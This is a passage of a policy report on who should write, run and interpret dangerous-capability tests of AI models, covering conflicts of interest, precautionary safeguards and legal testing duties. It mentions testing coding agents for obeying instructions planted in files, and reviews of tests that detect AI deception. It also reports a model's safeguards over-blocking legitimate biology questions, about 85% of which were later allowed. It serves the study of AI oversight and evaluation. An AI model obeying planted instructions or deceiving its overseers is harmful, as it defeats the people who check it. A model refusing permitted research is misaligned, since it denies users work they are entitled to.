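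In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its first guidance for third-party evaluators, *Best Practice* (2026). It covers tests that are graded by software and use questions other people have already written. *Best Practice* recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure before they choose a test, and check that the test isn't so easy that all the leading models get similar scores. It also recommends that they record how they tried to draw out a model's abilities, and compare a sample of the software's grades with human ones.

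The guidance warns that evaluators who automate their tests may be tempted to measure whatever a computer can easily score. In biology, they might test whether a model knows facts about a virus because nobody has found an easy way to grade a laboratory plan.

If evaluators in different countries follow the same steps, governments can compare their results more easily. But the guidance doesn't explain how to write new tests or interpret results. It also leaves out expert assessments, red-teaming, uplift studies and tests of agents, the methods that most need specialists. A new evaluator could use it to run a set of virology questions properly, but would need other guidance to decide whether a high score meant the model was dangerous.

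The network plans to work on agents next, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). In articles by its members on related questions, Canada's institute argues for being as open as possible about methods while withholding CBRN questions and details of jailbreaks, and France's institute recommends starting with quick tests and going deeper only if they find something. The French approach resembles UK AISI's, and both can overlook an ability that the quick tests miss.

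### Gaps in the system

The shortage of qualified people limits everything else. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and Apollo has assigned six people to OpenAI for four months. At Anthropic, the embedded METR team can't share its work even with METR colleagues who work with the company on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets but prevents the team from asking those colleagues to check its reasoning. More government money would help only gradually, because it takes years to train a virologist who also understands language models.

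Timing is another problem. Embedded evaluators can work throughout development, but the SecureBio review covers a report that Anthropic has already written. Executive Order 14409 allows the American government 30 days before release for cyber tests, but even that would be too short for the slowest biological tests. Testers could run prepared question sets and several rounds of red-teaming in 30 days, but they couldn't repeat the trial by Hong and colleagues, which took eight weeks in the laboratory alone.

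Gottheimer and a Republican colleague, Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November to make government testing mandatory. MeriTalk reports that developers of the most powerful models would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access before release, along with information about training and safety tests. The reviews would cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological and radiological weapons. The NSA would have 30 days, which could be extended by another 30, and developers would generally have to follow its recommendations.

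The bill would end the government's reliance on developers' consent, but it wouldn't fix the shortage of staff. If the NSA missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway, so a shortage of biologists might lead to the release of dangerous models. The bill's prospects are also uncertain. Democrats won majorities in both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) finds it unclear what form their AI legislation will take. If the bill hasn't passed when the new Congress meets in January, it will have to be reintroduced.

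Private evaluators also have reason to stay on good terms with the companies they test. A firm that a developer pays may fear losing its next contract if it publishes a damaging report. An evaluator that takes no money still needs the developer's permission to access the model, and Reuters notes that Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them. Rights to publish without approval help, but they don't oblige a company to invite a harsh critic back. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

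Under a fairer arrangement, developers would pay into a common fund and an independent body would choose the evaluators. The body would need enough technical knowledge to tell a good evaluator from a lenient one, and developers would have to accept evaluators they hadn't chosen. The body couldn't create more experts, so in its early years it would probably choose from much the same small group of evaluators.

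## How can the line between in-house and specialist testing be drawn?

The simplest way to divide the work is by subject. Outside specialists would test whether a system can help with CBRN weapons or replicate autonomously, and developers and deployers would test everything else. This rule gets the clearest cases right, since almost any company can check whether its email agent leaks a customer list but none can write the answer key for a test on nuclear weapon design.

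The rule fails for much of biology. Meta's staff could run virology questions on Code World Model because specialists had already written the questions and answers, and none of it required state secrets. According to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) is one of the three most common publicly described tests in AI companies' assessments of biological risk.

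Some cyber tests can be done in-house, while others need specialists. A software company can check whether its coding agent stays inside an assigned folder. To find out whether a model can take over a company network, testers need a simulated network, a model without safeguards and a barrier around both. Some cyber tests are also secret, such as those the American government runs under Executive Order 14409.

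Replication doesn't fit the rule either. AI companies already employ most of the engineers a replication test needs, but they may not have a safe place to run it.

### The Oxford memo

Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) sort tests by what they require. Their memo, *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, was written for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative at the University of Oxford. It compares four ways to organise the development of a test, which includes choosing the threat model, writing the tasks and deciding how to score them.

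| Who develops the test | Advantages | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Independence, secure handling of information, access to classified material | Takes a lot of public resources and doesn't help other test developers to grow |
| A government institute with contracted experts | Specialist knowledge, access to classified material, easier oversight | Takes a lot of resources and coordination |
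| An outside group with a grant | Freedom to experiment, and several groups can check one another's work | Less quality control and public accountability |
| The AI company | High expertise at low cost | Conflict of interest, less quality control |

The choice between them depends on eight numbered criteria, although the memo's abstract counts nine. Four concern the risk:

- Subject expertise. Even a simple set of virology questions takes a virologist to write.
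- Sensitive information. Private firms can get some security clearances, but they struggle to do large-scale work with classified material and can't use the most sensitive material at all. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn against exaggerating this obstacle, since a test of whether a model can troubleshoot an experiment needs no clearance.
- Urgency. If serious harm could come soon and no good test exists, whoever can develop one fastest should do it.
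- Incentives. The more important it is to prevent the harm, the more closely the developer of the test needs to share the public's interest in preventing it.

The other four concern the method:

- Model access. Some tests work on any model, while others need repeated adjustment to a particular one.
- Cost, including computing power.
- Technical skill, for example in prompting or in analysing a model's internal workings.
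- Verifiability, meaning how easily a government could check that someone else's test works.

To apply the criteria, a government would first ask who is capable of developing the test, which rules out anyone without the necessary expertise, clearances, access or money. It would then ask which of the capable candidates is most suitable, based on who would be fastest and most efficient, and whether they are independent enough given the size of the risk. If a candidate has a conflict of interest, the government should ask whether it could detect a faulty test, and how long that would take.

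The memo doesn't rank the criteria, and they can conflict. The fastest candidate will often be the AI company, which also has the most to gain from an easy test. Verifiability can resolve this conflict, because a government can let the company write the test if the government can check the result. This works well for software tasks, where an outsider can rerun the test, but less well for biological proxy tasks, where a government may need its own specialists to notice that a proxy is too easy.

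### Three worked cases

Thurnherr and colleagues apply their scheme to three examples, two of them about biological weapons.

One test measures whether a model can give detailed instructions for developing advanced biological weapons. The testers need nearly full access to the model's internals and may need classified information. The potential harm is large, and standard methods are lacking. The memo recommends that government institutes develop this test themselves.

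The other biology test is an uplift study, which measures whether a model helps people by giving them unclassified information. It also requires scarce biological expertise, but no secrets or special access to the model. For this kind of test, the memo recommends that governments fund several outside groups. Governments might also require AI companies to develop some of these tests, provided that others can verify them.

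The third example is a test of whether people can misuse a model for cyberattacks through its ordinary interface. Many people outside government understand cybersecurity, and most of the information is unclassified, so the recommendation is the same as for the uplift study.

The two biology tests concern the same danger but go to different organisations, because only one needs secret information and deep access. This is a strong argument against assigning tests by subject.

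Some of the memo's assumptions look weaker now. It treats an uplift study as relatively cheap because it involves no long technical process, but a small grant wouldn't pay for anything like Amazon's attack-plan study or the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues. The memo's cyber example is also narrower than the tests that caused trouble in 2026, in which agents had tools and reduced safeguards.

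The memo's criteria leave out containment. This is understandable in a memo about developing tests, since a hacking exercise can't harm anyone while it is only a written plan. But it becomes a serious gap if a government uses the same criteria to decide who should run the exercise.

### Running and interpreting a test

Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that developing, running and interpreting a test overlap. Someone who draws out a model's abilities by hand has to try different approaches on that model and adjust them, so developing the method can require as much access to the model as running it. Interpreting a score may also require knowing how the test was made.

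Writing a test, running it and interpreting the result need different people. An organisation needs virologists to write a virology test. To run it, the organisation needs access to the model, skill at elicitation and a secure place for the questions, but an engineer can do most of the work. Interpreting the result takes subject expertise again, because someone has to judge what the score means for a real attacker. Independence also matters most at this stage, because the evidence is rarely conclusive.

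*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic relied largely on subjective evidence when it judged the chemical and biological risk of Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the unpublished information behind that judgement. The reviewers want an outside assessor to see all the data, ask follow-up questions and publish a conclusion, which wouldn't require anyone to repeat the tests.

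### Public accountability and efficiency

Other industries have faced the same choice for decades. In *Public vs Private Bodies*, Stein, Gandhi and colleagues (2024) compared nine auditing regimes, most of them American. These include aircraft certification, medical software approval, company account audits and cybersecurity at nuclear power plants. For each regime, they recorded who develops the audit, who collects the evidence and who judges it.

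They also rated each industry from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on factors such as the possible harm to outsiders, the uncertainty of the risks, the cost of checking a company's claims and the sensitivity of the information. Nuclear cybersecurity averaged 2.66 and aviation 2.43, while accounting and radio devices each averaged 1.43. Public bodies tended to do more of the auditing in higher-rated industries. In aviation, they are heavily involved in collecting the evidence, judging it and checking the auditors. For radio devices, private auditors do the first two jobs and the public body does the third.

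Stein and colleagues explain the pattern as a trade-off. Public bodies answer to the public and can see secret material, but they are slow to expand. Private auditors can expand with demand, but they may be lenient with a company that decides whether to rehire them. Independence is worth the extra cost when an audit is critical to safety, but efficiency matters more when there are thousands of low-risk products to check.

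Cybersecurity is also a mixed case, averaging 2.66 for nuclear plants but only 1.86 for power grids and for defence contractors. The skills overlap heavily, but the possible harm and the secrecy of the information differ.

Stein and colleagues recommend that public bodies be directly involved in tests that concern critical risks, need access to a model's internals and involve sensitive information. Private auditors could run standard question sets through a model's ordinary interface, under public oversight. The researchers estimate that a country like the United States would need hundreds of public staff for this, far more than CAISI has.

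The study is good evidence that governments make this trade-off, but it is weak evidence that they make it correctly, because it describes who does the auditing and doesn't measure how well they do it. The researchers also acknowledge that nine cases are too few to separate the effect of risk from the effects of history and politics.

### Who gains from a good result?

A developer has an interest in a low score on a dangerous-capability evaluation, because a high one may delay a release or require it to pay for stronger safeguards. This interest can affect the result even if the developer's staff are honest. A team that has spent two weeks failing to get a model to show an ability has to decide whether to try for a third, and a launch date makes it tempting to stop.

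Outside evaluators can also have conflicts of interest. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work as an evaluator, and the two companies already run a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. In AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories ask that embedded evaluators have no other significant commercial business with the company they assess. Accenture would probably fail that condition. Anthropic concedes in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no settled system exists for funding independent evaluation.

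Non-profit evaluators depend on donors. Transluce's *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that Transluce received 32% of its 2025 revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. All of this money came as unrestricted donations, and Transluce had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated the policy. It is now assessing OpenAI, so a sceptic could suspect it of favouring either company, though nothing suggests that it does. Few organisations disclose as much about their funding.

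The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of 12 organisations, has also written AEF-1, a standard for independent evaluation. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that many of the members are closely tied to AI companies through their donors and former employees. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) adds that the standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. Those gaps would be easy to close. Bak-Coleman also complains that an evaluator may soften a report to get invited back, which is harder to address because disclosure doesn't remove the incentive.

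Stricter rules also reduce the number of people who can do the work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes protocols for its embedded assessors that cover conflict disclosures and cool-off periods. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reports talks about preventing evaluators at one company from working at another at the same time. There are so few specialists that a ban on every past connection could leave nobody qualified to test for biological risks.

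It therefore makes sense to set the strictest rules for interpreting results. A developer with a conflict of interest can still run a useful test if it keeps full records, but it shouldn't be the only one to decide what a worrying or reassuring result means.

### A sequence of six questions

The sequence below combines the memo's criteria with the three jobs that Stein and colleagues distinguish, and adds questions about harm and containment because of the incidents of 2026. It is not a published standard. An organisation should apply it to one test at a time and decide separately who writes the test, who runs it and who interprets it.

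1. Could the test itself cause harm? If the questions, answers or transcripts would help an attacker, or the test would produce a more dangerous model, the organisation should look for a safer proxy task. If there isn't one, specialists with secure facilities should handle the hazardous part.
2. Can staff judge the answers? If not, outside experts need to write an answer key or grade the results. With a reliable key, staff can run the test again without them.
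3. Is restricted information needed? If so, a government has to do at least that part.
4. Is the necessary model access available? A test of a model's full ability usually needs a safeguards-off model, and may need fine-tuning. If the tester can't get these, the developer has to run the test or provide more access.
5. Can the effects be contained? The tester needs evidence about this particular setting, such as a failed attempt to reach an outside address. Without it, nobody should run the test, however expert they are.
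6. Does the tester gain from a favourable result? If so, someone without that interest should check the interpretation. The greater the possible harm, the more of the evidence that person should see.

The first five questions establish who can do the work safely and roughly match the memo's first step. The question about suitability comes last because an independent tester is no use if they can't judge the answers or contain the agent.

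If the answers point to different organisations, those organisations have to share the test. This happened with Anthropic's nuclear classifier, because the government had the secrets and the company had the model.

### The sequence in four cases

#### A firm that deploys a coding agent

A bank that wants an agent to fix errors in its software needs to know whether the agent strays from its task, obeys instructions an outsider has planted in a file, or reveals passwords. The bank can use invented passwords, so the test material is harmless. Its engineers can judge the results, and they can run the agent with the bank's own tools and permissions, which is all the access they need. They can contain the test by using a copy of the code on a machine with no real passwords and no outside connection.

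The bank should therefore do this testing itself. The team that wants the agent has an interest in a good result, so the bank's security staff should read the logs.

To test whether the underlying model could break into other companies, the bank would need a model with its safeguards off and a closed range, and it has neither. The model's developer or a specialist should run that test. The European Union's code of practice assigns responsibility in a similar way. Its safety chapter applies to providers of the general-purpose models that pose the greatest risks, not to the AI systems that others build on them, according to *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025).

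The bank should repeat its tests when the agent changes. According to AISI, changes that might justify testing a system again include new tools, such as web search, and fine-tuning for a particular field.

#### A frontier developer's new general model

A large developer has the access, computing power and engineers for most tests, but it also has the most at stake in the results. The sequence divides the work between the developer and specialists differently for each test.

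| Test | Who writes it | Who runs it | Who interprets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long software tasks | The developer's engineers | The developer | The developer, with logs available to an outside evaluator |
| Written virology questions | Outside virologists | The developer | Virologists with no stake in the release |
| Attack on a simulated company network | A security firm or government institute | Whichever of them can show that the setting is closed | Outside security specialists, with information from the developer |
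| Separate steps of replication | The developer's security engineers, with outside fraud specialists | The developer, on an isolated network | An outside evaluator |
| Nuclear weapon design | Government staff with clearances | Government staff with clearances | Government staff with clearances |

The European code requires developers that sign it to have independent external evaluators test their models. According to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a developer is exempt if it can show that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it was unable to appoint a qualified evaluator. The second exemption is practical, but it is most likely to apply in the fields where specialists are scarcest, such as biology.

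#### An open-weight release

The developer of a downloadable model has to assume that users will fine-tune it and remove its refusals. Thurnherr and colleagues argue that test developers need as much access to a model as the people who might misuse it. They suggest testing some closed models the same way, because someone might leak the weights. The European code also requires elicitation that matches the abilities of likely misusers, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025).

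The developer has all the access it needs for this, but the first question now matters more. If the developer fine-tunes the model on hazardous biology to see how much an attacker could gain, it creates the model it is worried about. That work should take place in a secure setting with biologists present, and the developer should delete the tuned weights once it no longer needs them as evidence.

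For open models, outside interpretation should come before release, because the developer can't take the weights back if a later test gives a dangerous result. After release, anyone can test the model without permission, which is good for research. Stein and colleagues recommend that evaluators develop their methods on open models and then use them on closed ones.

#### A research group with virology data

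Suppose a university group fine-tunes a downloadable model on virology papers and its own laboratory records to help its members plan experiments. Under a rule based on subject, outside specialists would do the testing, but the group's own virologists are specialists. They can judge the model's answers, they have its weights, and they probably don't need classified information.

Virologists who train an existing model further may still be poor testers of it. They aren't necessarily good at drawing out a model's abilities, and they may be used to information that would be dangerous in other hands. They also want to publish. The original developer's safety results don't show whether the retrained model is safe, because the developer tested the model before the new training.

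The group could give the same private virology questions to the original model and the tuned one, with help from an elicitation specialist, and compare the scores. To keep the questions private, it could ask SecureBio or another holder of such questions to run them. If the tuned model scores substantially higher, a virologist from outside the group and someone with biosecurity experience should judge the result before the group shares the weights. Until then, the group should limit access to named people. This is reasonable for a model that might help strangers with dangerous experiments, and it takes far less work than a laboratory trial.

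### Objections

#### The line keeps moving

A test that needs specialists this year may be routine for developers to run in-house next year. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), for example, became routine once virologists had written it. Specialists can be needed again when models outscore the experts, because developers then need a harder test.

Tests rely on the assumptions that the threat models are comprehensive, the proxy tasks are valid and the elicitation is good enough. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that many such assumptions can't currently be well justified. An organisation might therefore bring a test in-house because it seems well established, when nobody has checked whether its proxy tasks are valid.

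These are good reasons not to write a fixed list of subjects into law, but they are weaker objections to a set of questions, which an organisation can ask again after any major change to the model or the test. Movement of the line can also be a sign of progress. Stein and colleagues found that public bodies in aviation, nuclear cybersecurity and several other fields learned from continued access to companies' information, which let them write more standard guidelines and, over time, leave more of the auditing to private firms.

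A review after every major change relies on someone noticing the change. UK AISI had plenty of expertise and was still slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved. Decisions to test in-house, or to accept a particular level of containment, should therefore also expire on a set date unless someone renews them.

#### Specialists can concentrate power and hide mistakes

If only a handful of organisations are allowed to test for biological or nuclear dangers, they gain influence over which models reach the public. They could also share blind spots that go unnoticed because their work is secret. Thurnherr and colleagues worry that a government institute could become a "single point of failure", particularly if its budget falls.

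In-house testing has the same problem, because a developer can hide its mistakes just as easily. Reuters has seen a contract that can bar evaluators from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. The better remedy is to restrict only the hazardous or secret part of a test and let several organisations do the rest. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks companies to embed more than one evaluation organisation and to let them report where their conclusions differ. The public would learn more from a disagreement between two evaluators than from a single approved verdict.

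Thurnherr and colleagues also suggest that government institutes could negotiate model access on behalf of private evaluators and accredit the good ones. This would make evaluators less dependent on a developer's goodwill but give the institutes more power over who can enter the field. For nuclear weapon design, competition is hardly possible, so the objection still mostly applies.

#### In-house teams know the model best

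Developers' staff know which prompts work, which tools suit the model and what went wrong in training. An outsider who arrives a week before release may miss an ability that any of those staff could have demonstrated. UK AISI implicitly accepts this by asking for regular technical discussions with the company's most experienced evaluators, including about their elicitation methods and test results.

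Employees can also tell outsiders what to look for. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale says in the NPR story *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that employees "help you find your blind spots". She criticises OpenAI's embedded programme because none of the assessors can read the company's internal messages and only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to employees outside the approved list, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

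The objection is right that developers should take part in running tests, since they know their models well. But that knowledge doesn't make them experts in virology, and the company still has an interest in the result. Mixed arrangements use the developer's knowledge without leaving the developer to judge its own model.

In the most common arrangement, experts build a test and the developer runs it, as Meta did with SecureBio's questions. This is quick, and the weights never leave the company. But the developer sees the questions and might train on them, even by accident. The developer might also put too little effort into elicitation. The experts can keep some questions back and run those themselves, then compare the two scores. For a similar reason, UK AISI asks companies to guarantee that they won't log its tests. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*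 (2025) argues that outside tests of proprietary models need to protect both sides' secrets.

In another arrangement, the developer collects the evidence and an outsider judges it. METR reviewed the part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that deals with automated AI research in this way. The evidence, much of it unpublished, included Anthropic's own tests, its monitoring and a survey on its internal use of models. METR tries to indicate in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&amp;D" section* where its conclusions rely on evidence that the public can't see. It didn't review whether Anthropic was right to leave that evidence out of its report.

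Outsiders can also examine the tests themselves. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to assess how well OpenAI's internal tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. A similar review of a developer's biology tests would need virologists as well as AI researchers, but only for a few weeks. The reviewers could look for unsound proxy tasks and incomplete elicitation, the faults a developer is least likely to find in its own work.

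## What must a developer do about a capability it cannot test itself?

A developer may know exactly who ought to run a test and still not get one. The few qualified biologists may be busy, the government may not offer a classified test, or nobody may have invented a good method. The developer then has to decide about release without the result. It has five options, and it will often need more than one of them:

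- Commission an outside test. This is the best choice if a qualified evaluator is free, can use a version of the model without safeguards and has time to finish before the decision. The test also has to cover the missing capability. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Claude Opus 5.5 before its release, but looked only at AI research and development, so its results are no evidence about biology.
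- Rely on results for another model, such as the one a product is built on. This is sound only while the two are alike in the ways that matter for the harm in question.
- Assume that the capability is present and add safeguards. This works if the safeguards address the danger and users can't remove them.
- Restrict or delay release. This suits downloadable models, whose safeguards users can strip out, and cases where better evidence will arrive soon. A developer can also hold back one feature, such as a connection to laboratory robots, and release the rest.
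- State plainly that nobody tested the capability. A developer should do this whichever other option it chooses, but the statement alone protects nobody.

### When results for another model can be reused

Developers often argue that if a stronger model can't do something dangerous, a weaker one probably can't either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 bases its overall conclusion on the finding that the model doesn't advance the frontier beyond the company's most capable model. Anthropic similarly reasoned that Claude Sonnet 5 was below the company's threshold for automating AI research because it did worse than Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation.

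This is a reasonable way to save scarce experts' time. But a model that is weaker overall may be stronger in one narrow field, so the developer needs to compare the two models on the relevant tests. And if the developer misjudged the stronger model, it will repeat the mistake with every model it later compares with that one.

A developer can also apply an older model's test result to a slightly newer one, if it sets limits in advance on how much the two can differ. Anthropic's limits in 2025 were a fourfold rise in effective compute (roughly, computing power adjusted for better training methods) or six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements in elicitation. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.1 had reached neither limit relative to Opus 4, so its policy didn't require new tests, though it ran some automated ones anyway.

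Such a limit suits a developer's gradual updates to its own models. It is a poor guide for someone who adapts a model for a special purpose, since a small amount of fine-tuning on laboratory records could change what the model knows about viruses without coming anywhere near a fourfold rise in compute. A reassuring result for the original model stops applying after any of four changes:

- Fine-tuning can teach a model new skills or bring out old ones that the first testers missed.
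- New tools can let a model do what it could previously only describe. A result for a chatbot doesn't cover the same model connected to software for designing proteins.
- Without safeguards, the model gives users help that it used to refuse.
- Once the weights are public, anyone can make the other three changes. The original result holds only if the testers tried what a capable stranger would try.

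Some published scores depend heavily on safeguards. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, a report by the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, gives each model a safety score for hazardous biological knowledge. The score is the average of four percentages: the share of questions the model got wrong on each of two knowledge tests, and the share of harmful requests it refused on each of two others. A score below 55% is an early warning. From the published figures, the score for Llama 3.1 8B, a small downloadable model, is

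(28.4 + 52.0 + 100 + 74.0) ÷ 4 ≈ 64%.

If someone trained away all its refusals and left its knowledge unchanged, the score would be

(28.4 + 52.0 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 ≈ 20%.

The model goes from comfortably safe to far below the warning line, although it has learned nothing new.

A worrying test result is safer to reuse than a reassuring one, because fine-tuning and tools are more likely to add abilities than to remove them. If the worrying result doesn't apply to the new model, the developer has added safeguards it didn't need. For example, Anthropic treated Claude Sonnet 5.5 as equally capable to Opus 5 and gave it the same protections against chemical and biological misuse.

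### Precaution as a substitute for proof

A developer that waits for proof adds stronger safeguards only after tests show that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer that takes precautions adds them unless tests show that the model is safely below it. The two policies differ only when tests are missing or ambiguous, in which case the first developer treats the model as safe and the second treats it as dangerous.

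#### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which are meant to withstand sophisticated non-state attackers. Its policy required these protections for any model that had reached the relevant threshold or that Anthropic hadn't yet shown to be far enough below it. Anthropic said it didn't know whether Opus 4 needed them.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) covers uplift trials on acquiring biological weapons, red-teaming by experts, several sets of virology tasks and a test of evading the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. Even with this evidence, Anthropic could no longer clearly rule out the danger, as it had for every earlier model, because the new model's knowledge had improved too much. It did rule out the need for the next level of protection, ASL-4, for this model, and the need for ASL-3 for the smaller Claude Sonnet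 4. A precautionary policy can therefore still distinguish between models, as long as the tests are good enough to clear some of them.

The new safeguards included more than 100 security controls and classifiers that block a narrow class of CBRN information. One of these controls limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights, so a thief would need a long time to copy such large files. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had started work on these measures although its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't require them. This preparation matters because a developer can't add safeguards at short notice if it still has to invent them. Anthropic said it might relax the protections if further study showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

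#### ChatGPT agent

OpenAI made a similar decision in July 2025 about ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and operates a computer to complete tasks. It treated the agent as having High capability in biology and chemistry, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could do this.

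OpenAI had the results of biology evaluations, but no laboratory evidence on what novices could do with such a product. The trial by Hong and colleagues was still under way in July. Its results came out seven months later and showed no significant effect on the main outcome.

#### Claude Opus 5.5

Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026 was harder because it involved two thresholds. CB-1 covers help with making known chemical or biological weapons, and CB-2 covers help with making novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2.

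Anthropic's evidence on CB-2 was largely a comparison with Claude Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from that model across the company's evaluations and still had several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5.1. These weaknesses limit how far the model can replace scarce human experts. The conclusion about Opus 5.5 is therefore only as good as the earlier one about Mythos 5.1, and Anthropic had disclosed no outside assessment of the unpublished evidence for that earlier conclusion. Outside evaluators, including METR and a firm called Frontier Design, tested Opus 5.5 before its release, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026). But METR states that its work was not meant to check whether the model complied with any of Anthropic's thresholds.

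The threshold itself had also changed. ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, records in *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification* that CB-2 used to describe help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. A model now meets it only if it could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a novel weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording seems harder to meet, since a model could speed up a good team considerably without being able to replace its best member.

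Anthropic seems to have been less cautious about CB-2 than it was about ASL-3 in 2025. When it released Mythos 5 in June 2026, Anthropic called its finding that the model was below CB-2 "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Under the policy it applied to Opus 4, that much doubt would arguably have triggered the next level of protection. In practice, the difference may be smaller than it sounds, because Anthropic gave Opus 5.5 the expanded biological safeguards it had developed for its most capable public models. The difference would be easier to judge if Anthropic said which further protections a CB-2 finding would have brought.

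### False alarms and missed dangers

The case for precaution depends on how the costs compare. Suppose that safeguards block legitimate work worth C, whether or not the dangerous capability is present, and prevent harm worth H if it is. If the probability that it is present is p, the safeguards are worth adding when

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H.

If the harm would be 100 times as great as the loss from the blocked work (an invented figure), the safeguards are worthwhile at any probability above 1%. A developer that can't show the probability is lower than that has good reason to add them, even if it thinks the capability is probably absent.

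H includes only the harm that the safeguards would prevent. If users can remove them within an hour of downloading the model, H is close to zero and safeguards are a waste of effort. The developer then has to weigh the harm against the much larger loss from not releasing the model at all.

Sceptics can object that nobody knows H, and that anyone who imagines a large enough catastrophe can justify blocking almost anything. Anthropic ran into this problem with Claude Fable 5. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company at first blocked almost all biology questions and accepted many false alarms. In August it rewrote its rules on what to allow, which cut blocks by about 85%. If people's questions stayed roughly the same, about 85% of the earlier blocks had stopped questions that Anthropic now considers acceptable.

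Some of the blocked work was valuable. Developing a live vaccine involves growing the pathogen it protects against, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on snake venom. A safeguard that stops such work may also lead to deaths, although nobody will be able to identify the people who died.

Missed dangers are also real. According to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*, Anthropic blocked scientists who had used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. This suggests that a user's training is a poor guide to whether a request is safe, though it doesn't prove what the scientists intended.

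A developer can often reduce C instead of arguing about H. When Fable 5's safeguards block a question, an older and less capable model answers it, so the user still gets help, though of lower quality. Organisations whose biological research is hindered by Opus 5.5's safeguards can apply to a verification programme, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026). Anthropic also narrowed Fable 5's restrictions within months, which is how precaution ought to work. A developer that starts with broad safeguards because it lacks evidence should keep collecting evidence, or the temporary safeguards will become permanent.

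### Duties to test, to use outsiders and to publish

Laws and voluntary agreements differ in which duties they combine. One may require a developer to test a model but not to involve anyone else, while another may require it to publish its results but not to run any particular test.

The European Union's code of practice contains the fullest duty to test. Developers that sign it promise to evaluate their most capable models for specified risks, including CBRN weapons and loss of control. The code also calls for independent external evaluators, who must know the field, have experience testing models and be able to keep information secure.

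The code lets a developer forgo outside testers in two cases. One is when the new model is "similarly safe" to a reference model, or safer. The reference model must normally have been through a full risk assessment. The new model must score no higher than it on relevant benchmarks, and no known difference between the two could be expected to raise the risk. This is a strict version of the argument from a stronger model to a weaker one. Opus 5.5 matches or exceeds Mythos 5.1 on many evaluations, so to use this exception Anthropic would have to show that Opus 5.5 scores no higher on the chemical and biological ones.

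The other exception is for a developer that searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but couldn't appoint one. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This rule is sensible because it excuses the developer from the test without letting it treat the missing test as evidence that the model is safe.

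California's SB 53 mainly requires developers to publish information. Large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish summaries of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators were involved. A developer that used no outside evaluators can meet that last requirement by saying so. The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

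A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. They scored 12 developers' frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from established risk management, and the best framework got 34%, while the median was 18%. Developers often wrote that they "may consider" an important step or would take it "as appropriate", and this vague wording makes a violation even harder to prove. Several also measured risk relative to their competitors' models, so standards could fall across the whole industry without any company breaking its own rules.

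New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows the Californian approach. Illinois' SB 315 requires more outside involvement, with annual independent audits from 2028. An audit doesn't necessarily test capabilities, because an auditor can confirm that a developer followed its procedures without asking the model about viruses, for example. The White House accord of September 2026 also provides for outside audits, but it is voluntary.

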